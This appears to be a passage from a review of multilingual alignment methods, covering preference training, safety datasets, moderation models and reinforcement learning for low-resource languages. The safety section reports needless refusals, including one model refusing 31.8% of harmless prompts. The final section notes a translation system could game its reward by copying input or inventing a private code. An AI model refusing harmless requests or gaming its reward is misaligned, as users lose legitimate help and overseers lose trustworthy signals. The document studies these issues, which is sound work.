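−log σ(β log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)])

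Here π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected answer drops faster, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the model writes better Swahili.

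*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,000 English pairs that GPT-5 translated into five languages. It also tested a method that adds the English answers to each translated pair and ranks all four. The good answer in the target language comes first, then the good English answer, the bad answer in the target language and the bad English answer.

The table shows how often GPT-5, again the judge, preferred the model's answers after preference training to its answers from before. The figures are percentages adjusted for answer length, and anything below 50 means training made the answers worse.

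| Language | Llama 3 8B: DPO | Llama 3 8B: ranking | Mistral 7B: DPO | Mistral 7B: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.2 | 62.5 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 59.2 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Korean | 65.0 | 68.5 | 51.5 | 62.9 |
| Swahili | 46.2 | 61.8 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 34.8 | 53.9 | 24.6 | 48.7 |

Ordinary DPO helped in the three larger languages but hurt in Swahili and Bengali, so it widened the gap. Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to unstable training when a model has too little grounding in the language. Ranking repaired much of the harm, but the trained version of the older Llama 2 still lost in both languages.

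A third method always treated the English answer as the rejected one, to stop models from replying in English, but it worked less well than ranking the answers. Llama 3 trained this way scored 28.7% on a Swahili reading test with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%, compared with 47.6% with ordinary DPO.

GPT-5 translated the training data and judged the results, so it may have favoured wording like its own. This possible bias makes the losses in Swahili and Bengali more convincing, but native speakers need to confirm the gains elsewhere.

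### Generating pairs in the language

A teacher model can also write preference data directly in the target language. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, did this for Chinese, using the official catalogue of Chinese undergraduate degrees to cover a wide range of subjects. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 requests across 724 subjects, and 65 models answered each. The researchers sorted the answers to each request into five groups by similarity, kept one from each group, and had GPT-4 compare those five in pairs.

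Models trained on this data did better than models trained on public datasets, including one 180 times as large. The catalogue ties the requests to what people study in China, which a collection translated from English would not do. Many countries have similar catalogues, so the approach could work in other languages.

The rest of the method is harder to transfer to low-resource languages. It needs a teacher model that writes the language well and dozens of models that can answer in it, and Chinese has both. GPT-4 also judged sets of answers that always included its own. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judge models tend to favour their own model family, so some of the labels may reflect GPT-4's style.

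### Using a model's stronger language to judge its weaker one

In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) labelled preference pairs without a teacher or a judge. They assumed that a model answers better in English than in its weaker languages, and that this difference remains after translation.

When a request exists in both English and German, for example, the model answers it in each language and translates each answer into the other. This gives a pair of answers in each language, and the one originally written in English is marked as better. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs with a version of DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

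GPT-4 checked 100 pairs in each language. Its judgments matched the assumed label 79% of the time in Japanese and 74% in Russian, but only 57% in Spanish and Italian, where Llama's direct answers were already fairly good.

After two rounds, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.8% to 19.3% in Russian, from 8.7% to 16.0% in German and from 18.1% to 21.2% in Spanish. It also rose in English, from 24.9% to 34.1%. Instruction tuning on the translated English answers alone gave a lower average across five languages (18.3% compared with 22.2%) and made English performance worse.

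An appendix covers three languages in which Llama was much weaker. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Language | Before | After two rounds, own translations | After two rounds, Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.1% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Thai | 2.8% | 28.1% | 29.1% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Swahili | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.5% |

Results in Thai improved tenfold, while those in Bengali and Swahili stayed close to zero. This may be because Llama knew Thai reasonably well but often failed to answer in it. In the main experiment, Llama frequently replied to Japanese and Russian requests in the wrong language, and preference training is good at correcting that kind of error. But even the preferred Swahili answers were Llama's own translations, and replacing them with Google's helped only a little. Yang and colleagues say that training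 at this stage can't make up for missing pretraining data.

*CroCo* replaced the assumption about English with a reward model. For each request, it paired the highest-scoring of the model's 64 answers with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In its tests on smaller languages, all the answers to a request were in the same language, so the leniency toward whole languages that Zhou and colleagues found would raise both scores in a pair and largely cancel out.

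The results for EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter European model, help separate two causes of improvement. Averaged over seven languages, instruction tuning on the original dataset's answers, which were translated for all languages except English, lowered test scores by 3.1 points. Instruction tuning on the model's own best answers lowered them by 0.8 points, while DPO on pairs of its own answers raised them by 0.7. Most of the 3.8-point difference between the first and last methods came from avoiding the translated answers, and the rest came from learning by comparison.

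This may also explain why Lee and colleagues saw DPO fail in Swahili, since they trained on another model's translations. When *CroCo* trained EuroLLM on answers from a different model, the gains shrank or disappeared.

In Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, the main judge model preferred EuroLLM's answers after direct preference optimization (DPO) to its earlier ones. That judge and the reward model both come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they may share biases. A judge model from Mistral gave smaller margins in six of the seven larger languages. No speakers rated any of the answers.

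### How many noisy labels replace a good one

If a judge's mistakes are random, more labels can make up for them. Let p be the share of pairs that a judge labels correctly. A judge that guesses has p = 0.5 and contributes nothing, so the useful signal in each label is

2p − 1

As a rule of thumb, the number of labels needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the share of labels the judge gets right. The term 2p − 1 is 0.8 for a judge that is right 90% of the time and 0.3 for one that is right 65% of the time. Matching the better judge therefore takes about seven times as many labels from the weaker one, since (0.8/0.3)² ≈ 7.1.

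Yang and colleagues measured 57% accuracy in Spanish and 79% in Japanese. By this rule, Spanish would require about 17 times as many pairs as Japanese. However, the 57% is hard to distinguish from guessing because only 100 pairs were checked.

When a machine produces the labels, it is practical to collect seven times as many to make up for random mistakes, but more labels don't correct consistent ones. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of Yoruba pairs, but nearly all its mistakes come from choosing an answer that reads like translated English over a more natural one. More labels would only strengthen the model's preference for translated-sounding Yoruba. With enough labels, the judge with 65% accuracy and random mistakes would teach the model the right preference, even though it is less accurate.

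Comparing several machine judges doesn't show which kind of mistake they make. In a sample of 300 Chinese pairs, Jin and colleagues found that six models agreed with each other about 93% of the time on average, while three native speakers agreed with the models about 83% of the time and with each other about 78%. The models may share a bias, or they may be more consistent than people. A small set of labels from several speakers, sorted by the type of fault in each answer, would be more informative than another machine judge.

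### Safety data that starts in English

Safety training done mainly in English has transferred unevenly to other languages, so developers have begun producing safety data in many more of them. The model has to learn to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them.

The largest recent effort is MSafeTemp, which Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) describe in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They built a training set of about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 harmful English requests. Google's Gemma 4 31B turned each request into a template, translated the template and filled it with different details, some harmful and some harmless. A second model checked the results. A separate test set covers 60 languages.

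Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on the data made models safer outside English and reduced needless refusals. Measuring both matters because a model can look safe by refusing too many requests. On one of their two test sets, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of the harmless requests, while Gemma refused 3.2%.

Safety experts who between them speak 11 of the languages reviewed a sample of the prompts. They rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Because many of the "harmless" requests seemed harmful to the experts, GPT-OSS's true rate of needless refusals may be lower than the measured rate, and a model trained to answer all these requests could become too permissive.

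For each language, Gemma also listed locally relevant groups, organisations and events, and Google's Gemini checked the list. About 97,000 of the training prompts, or roughly 5%, use these details, but they are inserted into templates derived from English requests. A kind of harm missing from the English collection therefore has no template, however many languages the developers add. The lists also depend on Gemma's knowledge of each place, which is probably most limited where the language has the least text.

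*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses 2,800 questions that professional translators checked in ten languages, and takes no answers from another model or any other outside source. However, the ten languages are mostly large ones, such as Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Even Bengali, which has the least text per speaker of the ten, has well over 200 million speakers.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of harmful requests. Within a language, literal translations and locally adapted requests had similar representations, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that models had learned from English safety training. This evidence is correlational, but if it holds up, safety data in the target language should help more than additional English data, even if some of it is translated.

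### Moderation models

Many services also use a separate moderation model to flag harmful requests and answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that two recent models have reported coverage of 17 and 119 languages, but that their multilingual training data is largely machine-translated English. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover 100 languages with safety data translated into only 13, all high-resource. It relies on similarities between languages to extend what the model learns to the rest.

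The clearest comparison of local and English data comes from Singapore, where people mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in everyday conversation. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a small moderation model that the Singapore government now uses. They trained the same design on different data and measured each version's average F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Average F1 |
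|---|---|
| Public English datasets | 45.3 |
| Comments from Singaporean forums | 80.3 |
| Both | 81.5 |

English data added little once the model had local comments. Some English datasets lowered scores so much that the team dropped them.

The team also had GPT-4o mini translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but removed the translations because adding them made the model worse. After reading a sample, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had softened abusive comments or missed their context. If an insult becomes a neutral remark in translation but is still labelled "harmful", the model learns to flag neutral remarks. The final training set has no text written wholly in Tamil, and Tamil remains the model's weakest language, with a score of 66.6 compared with 88.1 for Singapore's mixed English. Two competing systems scored about 73 on the same Tamil test.

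*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes the same problem in a moderation model for Southeast Asian languages, where careless translation of the training data reduced accuracy. It also cites evidence that, for most low-resource languages, translating a message into English before checking it works better than using a multilingual classifier. That approach needs only a model that can read the language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that such translation can lose the part of a message that matters for safety.

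### Why reinforcement learning is a form of self-training

Reinforcement learning counts as self-training because the model writes the answers it trains on. Unlike plain self-training, it also makes low-scoring answers less likely.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same request. It then gives each answer a weight:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

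R is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

The same formula can push a model out of the language it is supposed to use. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem posed in Ukrainian. Two solutions switch to English, and both are correct. Of the six in Ukrainian, only one is correct. A program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0, which the formula converts to weights of about +1.3 and −0.8. The weights add up to about +2.6 for the English solutions and −2.6 for the Ukrainian ones, so training moves the model toward English even though the reward does not depend on language.

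### Reasoning that drifts into English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) found this effect in practice and called it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate a set of school mathematics problems into five languages, then trained three small models on one language at a time. The reward depended only on the final number.

The table shows two of the models before and after training. "Accuracy" is the percentage of correct answers on new problems, and "share" is the percentage of words in the reasoning that were in the requested language.

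| Language | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: share | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 |
| Japanese | 56.0 → 62.6 | 97.0 → 96.4 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 96.5 → 95.8 |
| Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 |
| Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

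On average, drift is mild in Chinese and Japanese and severe in Thai and Ukrainian, as the paper concludes, but each of these two models collapsed in only one language. The third, OLMo 2, was trained mostly on English. It switched to English almost entirely in four languages, including Chinese and Japanese, and mostly in Korean. Drift depends on the model's own training as well as on the amount of text in a language.

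Harder training problems made Qwen more likely to drift away from Korean. It kept reasoning in Korean when it trained only on school problems. When the researchers added harder ones, the Korean share fell from 94.0% to 14.5%, while accuracy on a difficult test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

Rewarding Llama for using the right language kept its reasoning in Ukrainian, but accuracy rose less than when the model switched to English. Limiting how freely it sampled unlikely words had a similar effect. With a slightly lower sampling temperature, Llama kept about 81% of its words in Ukrainian, and its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 65.6%. That was about two-thirds of the gain it made when it switched to English and reached 70.9%.

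Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the use. Someone who needs only the result loses nothing when the model works in English, but a student in Kyiv who wants to follow the steps is worse off. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) choose the languages of the answers during training, picking whichever give the most useful comparisons.

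### Teaching the language before the reward

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, tried to keep models accurate and answering in the right language by adding a training step before reinforcement learning. They had GPT-5 nano solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, kept only correct solutions in the right language, and trained two small models on 30,000 of them.

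In the reinforcement learning that followed, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by

1 + β × φ

if its reasoning was in the language of the question. With β = 2 and φ growing from 0.1 to 1, a correct answer in the right language was worth 1.2 at first and 3 by the end. A correct answer in another language was always worth 1, and a wrong answer was worth nothing in any language. The model could therefore use other languages early on but had a growing reason to return to the right one.

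The table gives averages for Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, of which only Thai was in the training data. "Correct" means at least one of four attempts was right. "Language" is a score from 0 to 100 for staying in the language of the question.

| Training | 1.5B model: correct | 1.5B model: language | 4B model: correct | 4B model: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 39.1 | 74.1 | 4.1 |
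| GPT-5 nano's solutions | 31.4 | 55.4 | 70.8 | 88.7 |
| Solutions, then ordinary GRPO | 38.5 | 55.0 | 69.4 | 89.0 |
| Solutions, then the growing reward | 39.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 89.4 |

Training on the teacher's solutions produced most of the improvement in language. After that training, ordinary GRPO caused hardly any drift on this test, even though its reward did not depend on language. The growing reward added six points for the smaller model and almost nothing for the larger one. Training on good examples in the language seems to prevent drift better than rewarding the model for using it.

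Ki and colleagues report the best combination of accuracy and reasoning in the right language among the methods they compared, but the larger model still lost three points of accuracy in these four languages. On a second, easier test, it gained 15 points. A larger β kept the reasoning more consistently in the right language but lowered accuracy.

The method also depends on a teacher model that can reason in the language and on software that can identify that language. At the level of single words, the language score detects only switches into English.

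### Rewarding a translation that survives the return trip

The method in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* needs no text in the low-resource language. An English sentence is translated into that language and back, and the reward is the chrF++ overlap between the original sentence and the result. The researchers used 6,000 English sentences and two sizes of NLLB.

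The table shows chrF++ scores for the smaller system's translations from English, measured against human translations. In this comparison, back-translation used target-language text, which round-trip training did not have.

| Language | Before | Back-translation | Round-trip reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyula | 18.0 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
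| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 53.3 | 52.8 |

Round-trip training did best in the three languages that NLLB translated worst. With the larger system, its lead over back-translation shrank to 0.3 points or less in Wolof and Central Aymara but remained about two points in Dyula.

A system could earn this reward by copying its input, as in the failed back-translation runs in Polish, or by developing a code that only it could read. Scores against human translations rose in all six languages, so neither problem dominated. Training started from a system that already covered these languages and made only two passes over the data. A longer run or a weaker starting system could give different results.

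Attia and Aji also checked fluency with separate monolingual language models. After training, translations in five of the six languages were slightly more probable under these models. Dyula improved most, and Bhojpuri declined slightly. The check is independent of the reward, but probable text can still be bland or unnatural, and no native speakers rated the translations.
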